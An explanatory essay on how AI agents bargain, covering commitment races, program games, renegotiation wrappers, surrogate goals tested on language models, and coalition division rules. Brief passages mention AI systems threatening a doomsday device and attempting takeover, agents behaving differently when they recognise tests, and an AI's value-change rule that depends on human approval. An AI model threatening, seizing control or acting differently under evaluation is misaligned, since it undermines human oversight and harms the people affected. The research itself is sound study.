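A principal may profit from publicly binding its agent to a minimum share, even an unfair one. In the running example, A and B can earn 100 together and have fallbacks of 30 and 10. Suppose A binds its agent to accept nothing below 80. If B is certain that the agent cannot depart from its instructions, B has to choose between 20 and its fallback of 10, so it takes the 20. Splitting the gains above the fallbacks equally would have given B 40. In the alternating-offers game, B could ignore such an announcement because A would do better by backing down later. The commitment prevents A from backing down, so A earns more.

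B can do the same by committing to 60, which leaves 40 for A. Suppose each agent either commits at once or waits to hear what the other has done, and they split the gain equally if both wait.

| Payoffs of A / B | B waits | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| A commits to 80 | 80 / 20 | 30 / 10 |

If both commit, their demands add up to 140 and the talks fail. Committing gets A 20 more than waiting would if B waits, but 10 less if B also commits, so A should commit whenever it thinks the chance that B waits is above one third. The same threshold applies to B. If each thinks the other is equally likely to wait or commit, both commit and lose the whole joint gain of 60.

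An agent that learns of its counterpart's commitment before making its own does best to give way, so each agent has a reason to commit before it can learn what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

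The agents could instead make commitments that lapse if they prove incompatible. DiGiovanni points out that the agents may not want to do this. If B knows that A will back down when faced with a firm demand, B has a reason to make one, so A may prefer a commitment that never lapses.

More capable agents will not necessarily avoid the problem. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* contrasts bargaining with problems where all the agents prefer the same outcome and only need the technology to reach it. Greater capability helps agents develop that technology, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent, which may be growing more capable too.

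### Programs that read each other

Software agents may be able to make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this in 2004 with program games, in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and chooses the player's action.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes an early example, Preston McAfee's 1984 program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. McAfee's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else, because any change to the code makes the other program defect.

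The same method can support a deal on the shared machine. Suppose both agents submit a program with the rule "If the other program is identical to this one, give A 60 and B 40. Otherwise, flood the machine with useless requests." An agent that submitted a different program would trigger the flooding and get at most 15 if it is A, or 5 if it is B, so both keep to the deal.

But the rule works just as well with a division of 80 and 20, or 40 and 60. Any division that gives A at least 15 and B at least 5 can be an equilibrium, so the agents still have to settle on one. Even if two developers choose the same division, their agents could fail to agree, because programs that differ by a single character are not identical.

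DiGiovanni and colleagues show how agents that can read each other's code may still end up with nothing. Two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time.

| Time slot that both choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the two principals' programs choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Suppose each principal expects the other to submit a flexible program, which demands its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that never changes its demand. The best reply to a flexible program is an inflexible one, so both principals submit inflexible programs and the meeting does not take place. This happens even though each program can read the other's code, because the principals guessed wrongly about each other before they submitted the programs.

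### Before and after the commitments are known

Program games usually assume that the players submit their programs at the same moment. DiGiovanni drops this assumption in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026). In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, compete for a resource. Their interaction is split into the periods before and after T, the first moment when each knows which single program the other has committed to.

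After T, the programs bargain. Each states its demand and what it will do if the talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. If the programs lock in incompatible demands, each agent does what it said it would do.

Demands can be conditional. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if Bob's program refuses. Two agents with this program would take half each, since neither could prove that the other would concede everything. If Bob's program insisted on 70 per cent, they would fight.

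Before T, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- It can commit to restrictions on its program without choosing the whole program yet. For example, it might rule out ever accepting less than half, or hand its later decisions to a successor.
- It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, by thinking further or by developing better ways to commit.

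Closing a channel can help an agent because a commitment only influences those who hear about it. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she is bound to it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, expecting her to adapt. If she shows him that she will not learn of his commitment until hers is ready, he has less reason to commit to that demand. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob can close his channel too.

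In this model, each agent announces a policy for what it will do if bargaining fails, and the two policies together form the disagreement point. A designer would no longer have to estimate the fallbacks by simulating what the other side might do. But each agent knows the other will read its policy, so it may choose one as a threat, as agents do in Nash's game of threats.

DiGiovanni also avoids assuming that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. In the table of commitments above, only A commits in one equilibrium and only B commits in another, but nothing ensures that A and B expect the same one. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* argues that the usual ways of framing bargaining problems are confused. According to the summary on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, researchers should state what the agents believe about each other and work out the consequences.

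This is a sound way to study failures, since an analysis that assumes correct expectations leaves out the failures caused by wrong ones. But the model can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies the agents' beliefs. In the table, A commits if it thinks B has a 40 per cent chance of waiting, but not if it thinks the chance is 30 per cent, and nobody has data on what AI agents believe about each other's commitments.

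### Improvements that leave the demands alone

Even if nobody can make the agents' demands compatible, it may be possible to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever would have happened without it. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, each player has a representative play a game for them. The aim is to find new instructions that guarantee every player at least as much as they would get by telling the representatives to play the original game as well as they can.

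DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two parties about to fight over a territory instead accept a lottery in which each wins the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. Neither side gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the losses from fighting. But they have to agree on the odds, and parties that are ready to fight often disagree about who would win.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a method that does not require estimating the odds. The players play a "token" version of their game, in which every original payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. This changes only the scale of the payoffs, so the players should reach the token version of whatever outcome they would have reached in the original game. A payoff of 0 becomes 2, and a payoff of 4 becomes 4.4. Everyone gains as long as all the original payoffs are below 5. The guarantee depends on the players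 treating the two versions alike, which a language-model agent might not do if the token game uses different words.

### A demands 70 and B demands 50

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct safe Pareto improvements from programs that can renegotiate. Suppose A's principal wants 70 of the 100 and B's principal wants 50, and each has told its agent to flood the shared machine if the other refuses. If both flood it, no jobs run and both earn 0. Suppose also that the machine's owner accepts only divisions that give A at least 30 and B at least 10, which is what they earn by running their jobs as usual, without a schedule.

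Each principal keeps its original program, called the default, and wraps a renegotiation program around it. The wrapper works as follows.

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it does not, run the default against it.
2. Work out the default outcome, which is what the two defaults would do to each other. Here the demands add up to 120, so both agents would flood the machine and earn 0.
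3. Look up the improvement that the principal has chosen for this outcome. Suppose both principals chose "run our own jobs as usual", which is worth 30 to A and 10 to B.
4. Compare the two proposals. If they are the same, carry them out. If they differ, do what the defaults would have done.

Neither agent lowers its demand at any step. If B had demanded only 30, the defaults would have resulted in a split of 70 and 30, with nothing to renegotiate.

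The agreement test in step 4 requires both agents to propose the same improvement. If A proposes 70 and 30 while B proposes 50 each, the agents still flood the machine. They now disagree over which improvement to choose, which repeats their original dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already identified this difficulty and called it the selection problem.

To limit the damage when bargaining fails, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a list of improvements. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both agents. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A accepts any outcome that gives B no more than 30, and B accepts any outcome that gives A no more than 50. The best outcome on both lists gives A 50 and B 30. The agents lose 20, perhaps by leaving the machine idle for part of the day, which is much better than losing everything.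 Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, that each agent receive what the other's demand leaves for it, would produce the same division.

According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, the principals need to use the same fixed rule, but neither has a reason to insist on a particular one. A principal that dislikes the rule can shorten its list until the only outcome the rule can pick is the one that principal would have got under a different rule.

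### A floor under the losses

Principals will not always choose lists as generous as these, so DiGiovanni and colleagues look for improvements that even a principal that wants to bargain hard has no reason to leave out. They conclude that each agent can count on at least the payoff from its least preferred efficient deal. In the example, A's least preferred efficient deal gives 30 to A and 70 to B, and B's gives 90 to A and 10 to B. A can therefore count on at least 30, and B on at least 10.

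For example, if A's list contains only a 70–30 split and B's contains only a 50–50 split, the lists do not overlap.

1. A adds every outcome that gives B exactly 10 and A at least 30.
2. B adds every outcome that gives A exactly 30 and B at least 10.
3. The longer lists overlap at one outcome, 30 for A and 10 for B, so the agents run their own jobs instead of flooding the machine.

A risks little with these additions because none of them gives B more than B would get by conceding everything, so B gains nothing by bargaining harder to obtain one. This would not be true if A also added a division that gives A 40 and B 60. A version of B that would have accepted 70 for A and 30 for itself could then drop that division from its list and get 60 instead of 30.

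A also has to make its additions depend on how B's program chooses its list. Suppose A and B would otherwise have settled on an outcome worth 60 to A and 5 to B. If A's list always included an outcome worth 30 to A and 10 to B, the fixed rule might select it, and A would get 30 instead of 60. A's program can avoid this by adding only outcomes that are at least as good for both agents as the one they would otherwise have reached.

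The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Each program can read the other's code exactly and recognise whether it follows the renegotiation template.
- Both principals know all the payoffs.
- They choose their programs independently of each other.
- Each is certain that the other's program will not respond to an offer to renegotiate, or to the additions above, by bargaining harder.
- A principal that expects the same payoff with or without renegotiation chooses to renegotiate.
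- If someone adds outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for both agents as the one chosen before, the fixed rule must not leave either agent worse off.

The assumption about bargaining harder is the most doubtful. DiGiovanni now says that the program with lists needs reworking, because it offers the floor to any counterpart that renegotiates, however aggressively. B can then ask for more at little risk, because it will get 10 rather than 0 if the talks fail. The likely fix is to offer the floor only if B does not use the offer to bargain harder, but DiGiovanni has not yet confirmed that this works formally. Agents might also respond to crude signals. If B treats every agent that renegotiates as easy to exploit, A may do better by not renegotiating.

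Even if the repair works, the floor protects agents only from outcomes worse than complete surrender. It doesn't help a purchasing agent whose talks end in no sale, because walking away already gives the agent its fallback. It also would not help on the shared machine if the owner accepted every division of the 100, because the worst efficient deal would then give an agent 0, the same as flooding. Renegotiation matters when the agents can do each other serious harm. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80 per cent and would set off a doomsday device if refused. If both renegotiate, they each try to take over without using the device, which is still terrible but less so.

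DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that their method cannot guarantee more than the floor. If A is confident that B will accept A's favourite deal, A may leave out anything better for B, and B may reason the same way.

### When cheaper failure raises demands

Making failure less harmful can tempt agents to demand more. Suppose B would certainly accept a demand of 60 from A and might accept 70. If refusal leads to flooding and a payoff of 0 for A, A should demand 70 only if the probability that B accepts is above 60/70, or 86 per cent. If refusal instead leads to renegotiation and a payoff of 30, a probability above 75 per cent is enough. A might therefore demand more, and B could lose by agreeing to replace flooding with renegotiation.

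B can protect itself by renegotiating only with agents whose demands do not depend on renegotiation. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, A demands the same amount whether or not B takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B would not take part.

An agent can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. For example, A might demand 60 per cent from everyone because it expects most counterparts to renegotiate, when it would otherwise have demanded 50. Counterparts that refuse to renegotiate then face a higher demand than they would have if renegotiation weren't possible, and conflict with them becomes more likely. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to meet the stronger condition. A careful designer can fix the agent's demand and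 write down the reasoning before deciding whether the agent will renegotiate. However, a principal that already expects to add renegotiation later may still be influenced by that expectation.

### Surrogate goals

Renegotiation requires both agents to use a special kind of program, but a single principal can give its own agent a surrogate goal. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page.

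*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a threat against a business. Alice plans to threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Before she makes the threat, Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he cares about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to make Bob's agent give in. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

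Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000, his agent refuses half of the time, and Alice always follows through. The surrogate goal reduces Bob's expected loss from carried-out threats from $500 to zero. He still gives in and leaves the market as often as before. The surrogate goal does not harm Alice, and Bob does not have to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone.

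If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no particular reason to switch to the harmless one. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly more willing to give in to the surrogate threat, or slightly less willing to give in to the real one. Making it resist real threats has a drawback, because Alice may not know about surrogate goals and may threaten Bob in the usual way. If Alice doubts that the agent cares about burned money, Bob can offer her better odds of success with the surrogate threat to compensate for the risk.

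It matters whether the agent gets its surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An agent that already has the surrogate goal cares about burned money, so it has the same reason as before to avoid provoking threats. If Bob instead sets the agent's demands himself, knowing that he will give it a surrogate goal afterwards, he has nothing to lose from threats and may demand too much. Alice would then face tougher demands than without the surrogate goal, so she would have a reason to ignore it.

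A developer could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. But the rule exists to restrain an AI whose judgement may be faulty, and the exception would let that AI decide whether its new goal qualifies. A developer could avoid the problem by choosing the surrogate goal in advance.

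### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat as it would a real one. The surrogate goal was to prevent people from burning money. GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one of them, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive entry in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours, which would cost the company a certain amount of money, and the surrogate threat is to burn that same amount. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

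The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to real ones.
- A three-step method used separate conversations. The model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If so, it translated this into the corresponding real threat in a new conversation. It then responded to the translation in a third conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.
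- A variant of the three-step method used a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to translate.

In the three-step method, if the model detects and translates the threat correctly, it responds to the same kind of text as it would in a real case, so it should give in equally often. In a single conversation, the model might realise that nobody will really be harmed and refuse more readily.

The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the real threat and the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference between the two and averaged it over the scenarios, so giving in too often in one scenario does not cancel out giving in too rarely in another. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. The researchers also subtracted an estimate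 of the sampling noise, so a very small difference can produce a score below zero.

Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was a close second, and the prompt did much worse. The order was the same across models. Fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to real threats almost unchanged, with estimates below zero, while the prompt changed them noticeably. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios, so that result is weak evidence.

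Side effects matter because an agent that cares about burned money could waste resources preventing it. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which somebody might burn money but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5 |
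| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 |

The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, mainly because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method, which matches the real responses almost as well as fine-tuning and changes other behaviour less.

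In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Some strong models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote longer prompts to correct both problems, so the results describe models instructed to respond to threats in a varied and fairly sensible way.

The models are also old. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the researchers fine-tuned a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models may follow a simple prompt better, or may refuse all threats, in which case a surrogate goal would change little. The three-step method should transfer to newer models more easily than the exact scores, since it relies only on detecting and rewriting a threat.

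No threatening agent took part in the experiment, so it does not show whether Alice would switch to burning money. The agent being tested could only give in or refuse. If Bob's agent could also answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, it is unclear how it should respond to burned money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would be a more direct test.

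### Can one agent verify another's commitment?

All these methods require the other agent to believe the commitment. DiGiovanni's model assumes commitments are fully credible, the renegotiation programs read each other's code without error, and Oesterheld and colleagues say Alice has to trust that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal. If the other agent only partly believes the commitment, the result can be worse than if it didn't believe it at all.

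Suppose A says that it has locked in a demand of 80, and B puts the probability that this is true at q. B can accept 20 or insist on its equal share of 40. If A is bluffing, it gives way and B gets 40. If A is not bluffing, the talks fail and B gets 10. B should insist if

40(1 − q) + 10q > 20,

which holds whenever q is below 2/3. If A really has locked in the demand but can only raise B's confidence to one half, B refuses. A then ends up with 30, half of what it would have got without the commitment.

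What B has to check depends on the type of commitment.

| Commitment | What the other side has to verify | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed demand | The agent cannot accept less later | A contract with a penalty, or software that the principal cannot change |
| A token game | The players carried out the result as promised | Records that a court can examine afterwards |
| A renegotiation program | The program would have made the same demand if the other side had not renegotiated | The full code, or many test runs |
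| A surrogate goal | The agent gives in to surrogate threats as readily as to real ones | Training records and tests with both kinds of threat |

Courts can help enforce a commitment when a breach is visible afterward. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* concentrates on such commitments because contracts can enforce them, and argues that outside enforcement of any kind is hardly possible unless breaches can be seen. A court can check whether A paid what it promised, but it will struggle to establish what A's agent would have demanded from a hypothetical counterpart.

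Renegotiation depends on this sort of hypothetical behaviour. For a short program, B can read the code or run it against a version of itself that does not renegotiate. B would learn much less from a full copy of a language model. DiGiovanni hopes that surrogate goals might avoid the problem, since a counterpart would only have to verify the change of goal. But nobody can inspect a current model's goal as a separate line of code, so researchers infer it from behaviour, as Oesterheld and colleagues did, and that again requires many hypothetical cases.

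Tests can provide some of this evidence. If an agent behaves as promised in 20 tests out of 20, its true failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent, at a 95 per cent confidence level. It takes about 300 successes in a row to bring this limit down to 1 per cent. Comparing two rates is harder, because with 20 answers to a real threat and 20 to a surrogate threat in the same scenario, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 16 percentage points. The agent might also recognise the tests and behave differently in a real negotiation, or its owner might deploy a different version.

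Simple software around the model is easier to verify than the model itself. In the three-step method, a short program passes text between separate conversations, and an auditor can read the program and its prompts. DiGiovanni similarly suggests separating an agent's ordinary demands from a wrapper that handles renegotiation. The auditor could confirm that the wrapper never changes the demand, although the model inside might still behave unpredictably. Trusted hardware, like the kind Stephenson and colleagues proposed for handling secrets, could show the counterpart which version of the software is running. DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that carry out a transaction once certain conditions hold. These are better suited to payments than to promises about what a language model will say.

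Agents can also choose improvements that need little enforcement. Once both agents have agreed to run their own jobs as usual on the shared machine, neither earns more by flooding the machine, so each can expect the other to comply. An improvement that requires one agent to hand over money or leave its hours unused gives that agent a reason to cheat. That agent could place a deposit with a third party, which would have to exceed what it could gain by cheating.

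If both agents use the same platform, the operator can do most of the checking. Each principal submits a sealed demand and a sealed list of acceptable improvements. The platform opens them together, works out the default outcome and applies the agreement test, so neither side can gain by committing first or has to read the other's code. But an operator with that much control can often block the flooding too, leaving little for renegotiation to improve. Agents without a common platform have more to gain from limiting the damage, but they have less reliable ways to verify each other's commitments.

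## Dividing gains among three or more agents

If two agents fail to agree, each is left with its own fallback, but among three agents, two can still make a deal without the third. A designer therefore needs to know what each coalition, or group of agents, could earn by itself, as well as each agent's individual fallback.

Suppose A, B and C can earn 120 together and can pay each other. In pairs, A and B can earn 90, A and C can earn 60, and B and C can earn 30. Any agent alone earns 0. Since the individual fallbacks are all 0, splitting the joint gain equally gives each agent 40. But A and B then have only 80 between them, so they leave to earn 90 without C.

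The designer could try to keep the two-agent method by using what A could get from C as A's fallback against B. But the terms C offers A depend on what C could get from B, which depends on what B could get from A. Kramár and colleagues' Diplomacy program handled this circularity by repeatedly adjusting its estimates. Cooperative game theory instead starts from what each coalition could earn.

### The core

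The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. A division is in the core if the shares add up to what all the agents can earn together and each coalition's members receive at least as much in total as they could earn without the others.

In the example, A and B must together receive at least 90, so C can get at most 30. Similarly, B can get at most 60 and A at most 90. Any division of the 120 within these limits, with no share below 0, is in the core. The core rules out the equal split, which would give C 40, but it leaves most of the bargaining problem unsolved because A could get anywhere from 30 to 90.

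### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a single division of the gains. If the agents join the project one at a time, each adds some amount to the group's total earnings when it arrives. An agent's share is the average of the amount it adds over all possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 |
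| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The division of 55, 40 and 25 is in the core. A and B get 95 together, A and C get 80, and B and C get 65, and each total is more than that pair could earn on its own.

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the axioms behind the Shapley value. Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition must get the same share. An agent that adds nothing to any coalition must get nothing. If the agents face two separate projects, each agent's share of the combined project must be the sum of its shares in the two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies these axioms and distributes the whole total.

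These axioms don't guarantee stability, and the Shapley value can fall outside the core. If all three agents could earn only 100 together and the pairs' earnings stayed the same, C could get at most 10 in the core. The Shapley value would give C 18.3, so A and B could earn more by leaving C out. A designer who uses the Shapley value should therefore check that no coalition could earn more on its own than its members receive.

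### When no division is stable

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose that any two of the agents can earn 100, and that all three together also earn 100. If A and B agree on 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A now has nothing and can offer C 50. However the 100 is divided, some pair of agents can both get more by making a separate deal.

To prevent this, each pair would have to receive at least 100, so the three pairs' totals would add up to at least 300. That sum counts every agent twice, so the agents would need at least 150 to share, and they have only 100. The Shapley value gives each agent 33.3, so any two of them can do better by splitting 100 between themselves.

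Agents can still reach an agreement when the core is empty. If the first contract that two agents sign is binding, the bidding ends when they sign it, but the result depends on who makes the first offer and who receives it.

### Treating a coalition's deal as a limit

In the example with 120, a designer might use A and B's alternative deal to set their fallbacks. An equal split of their 90 would give A and B fallbacks of 45 each, and C's would be 0. Dividing the remaining 30 equally gives 55 to A, 55 to B and 10 to C.

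Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, argue against subtracting a coalition's alternatives in this way. In their rule, only the individual fallbacks enter the Nash product. The coalitions' alternatives, which they call threats even if they harm nobody, are used only to rule out some divisions. A coalition rules out, or blocks, a division if it has an alternative that makes all its members better off. The rule picks the unblocked division with the largest Nash product.

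The individual fallbacks are 0, so without coalitions the rule would give each agent 40. If A and B can threaten to leave with any split of their 90, they must get 90 between them. The rule then gives 45 to A, 45 to B and 30 to C. A and B get just enough to stay, as an agent with a good outside option does in two-agent talks.

Ray and Vohra derive the rule from adapted versions of Nash's axioms, a continuity condition, and one new axiom. The new axiom applies when a rule chooses between two divisions that no coalition can block. There must be some way to scale up every agent's payoffs, without changing the threats, such that the rule still selects the same division.

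Their example shows how subtraction breaks this axiom. Two of three agents can earn 2 as a pair, and the feasible payoffs are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). A rule that subtracts 1 from the payoff of each member of the pair and then multiplies the results ranks the two equally, since 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4 are both 4. If every payoff doubles and the rule still subtracts 1, the products become 50 and 72, so the rule no longer selects the first. The same happens for any other way of scaling the payoffs up. The axiom matters only for such ties, but it still rules out subtraction.

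Ray and Vohra then ask which threats a coalition could carry out. If A and B left, they would have to divide their 90 by the same rule, so their only credible threat is to take 45 each. Giving just one of them 45 defeats this threat, because that agent then gains nothing by leaving. The rule now has two answers, one in which A gets the 45 and one in which B does.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
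| Equal split | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A and B's deal entered as fallbacks | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| Ray and Vohra, if pairs may threaten any split | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Ray and Vohra, if pairs may threaten only an equal split | 45 or 37.5 | 37.5 or 45 | 37.5 |
| Shapley value | 55 | 40 | 25 |

The version with equal splits always has a solution if merging two separate coalitions never lowers their total earnings. In the case with an empty core, it gives 50 to each of two agents and nothing to the third, but does not determine which two. It also assumes that agents hold out for equal splits, which is doubtful for software agents. If A gets 45 and B gets 37.5, both could gain by leaving and splitting the 90 they earn together into 48 for A and 42 for B. Ray and Vohra rule this out because B would hold out for 45, but if the two agents can sign any contract, B might accept 42.

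### Who proposes, and in what order

*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studies three people who divide a prize by majority vote, so any two can take all of it. Its theoretical analysis shows how misleading individual fallbacks can be. Suppose A, B and C take turns proposing a division of 100 in up to three rounds, and get 20, 30 and 40 respectively if all three proposals fail.

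1. In the last round, C needs one more vote. A's is the cheapest, so C gives A 20 and keeps 80.
2. In the second round, A expects 20 from waiting and C expects 80. B therefore gives A 20, keeps 80 and leaves C with nothing.
3. In the first round, C expects nothing from waiting and will accept any offer. A can claim the entire 100 with C's vote.

C has the highest fallback but the weakest position when A makes the first proposal, because B would leave C out in the next round.

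People bargained differently in games at the California Institute of Technology. Proposers who sought the vote of one weak partner claimed an average of 77 per cent in one-round games, 69 per cent in two-round games and just over 50 per cent in three-round games. Agranov and colleagues attribute the decline to complexity, which made weak partners harder to identify and led voters to give more weight to fairness. Agents that calculate better than people might exploit the procedure more fully. In theory, a platform can limit this by not revealing who will propose next, although withholding that information did not change the first proposer's share in the three-round games.

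### How the Shapley, coco and Nash rules are related

The Nash rule, the coco value and the Shapley value are each a special case of a solution that John Harsanyi published in 1963, though Diffractor's series *Unifying Bargaining* loosely describes them as equivalent. In Harsanyi's solution, every coalition prepares for a conflict with all the agents outside it. Each side chooses the actions that maximise its own total payoff minus the other side's, and an agent's share is a weighted average of these differences over all the coalitions it could belong to.

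For three agents that can pay each other, an agent's share is the sum of

- one third of what all three earn together,
- one sixth of each difference between a pair that includes the agent and the agent left out,
- one third of the difference between what the agent earns alone and what the other two earn as a pair.

In the example, A gets 120/3 + (90 + 60)/6 + (0 − 30)/3 = 55. This equals A's Shapley value because no coalition can affect what the others earn. With two agents, the method gives the coco value. The method gives the Nash rule if only the full group can gain anything and the fallbacks are fixed.

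The method also rewards threats, as the coco value does. Suppose A becomes able to stop B and C from earning their 30 without reducing its own payoff. The last term for A rises from −10 to 0, so A gets 65, while B drops to 35 and C to 20. Diffractor objects to this for the same reasons as in the two-agent case.

*Bargaining and Value* (*Econometrica*) derives two of these rules from a model of the negotiation. Its procedure for any number of participants leads to the Shapley value when they can pay each other, and to the Nash rule when only the full group can gain. In other cases it leads to another rule, the Maschler-Owen consistent value. Agreeing on which rule to use in the two simpler cases therefore does not settle which rule to use in general.

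### Agents that learned to form teams

Bachrach and colleagues tested whether agents that learn by trial and error would divide gains according to the Shapley value. Each of five agents had a weight, usually between 4 and 8, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win a fixed reward. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended and everyone outside the team got nothing. Otherwise, the game either continued with a new proposer or ended with no reward for anyone.

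The agents played 500,000 training games with 150 sets of weights, and the researchers tested them on 50 new sets. They compared groups of five trained agents with groups in which a hand-written program replaced one of them. The trained agents earned an average of 20.3 per cent of the reward. A program that asked for a share proportional to its weight earned 17.8 per cent, and one that used Shapley values earned 18.5 per cent.

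The size of this advantage is uncertain. Five agents that share one reward cannot average more than 20 per cent each, so the 20.3 per cent figure cannot be a simple average over all five positions. The programs were also weak opponents, since they rejected an offer of exactly their target share half the time.

In a separate test with 20 sets of weights, the agents' average earnings were close to their Shapley values. The core was almost always empty because no agent was indispensable in games like these, but the agents still reached agreements, which were binding. When some agents had much stronger positions than others, the strong ones earned less than their Shapley values and the weak ones earned more. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value did not change this pattern, so they were probably not just misjudging their positions.

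In another version of the game, agents had to walk to a meeting area before they could form a team. The agent with the largest weight earned much less when it started far away, because the others could finish a deal before it arrived. The amount each possible team could earn was the same wherever that agent started. These were small networks trained for a single game, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would divide a reward.

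### Five language-model agents and a saboteur

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in repeated talks among five parties. It measured whether the parties reached a deal, not how they divided the gains.

Five parties negotiated projects with five issues and four options for each, giving 1,024 possible packages. A package needed four of the five votes to pass. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. Each of the other four had a private minimum score, and between 7 and 10 packages met all four minimums. Some of these four had instructions to hold out for more than their minimum. The same parties met in 20 negotiations of up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each series ten times.

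After each negotiation, the agents rated their trust in each other from 0 to 1, and they carried only these scores into the next negotiation. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation.

The table shows how often the parties agreed when the agents chose their own criteria for trust. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because the others either agreed almost every time or often accepted deals below their minimum.

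| Model and honest parties | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

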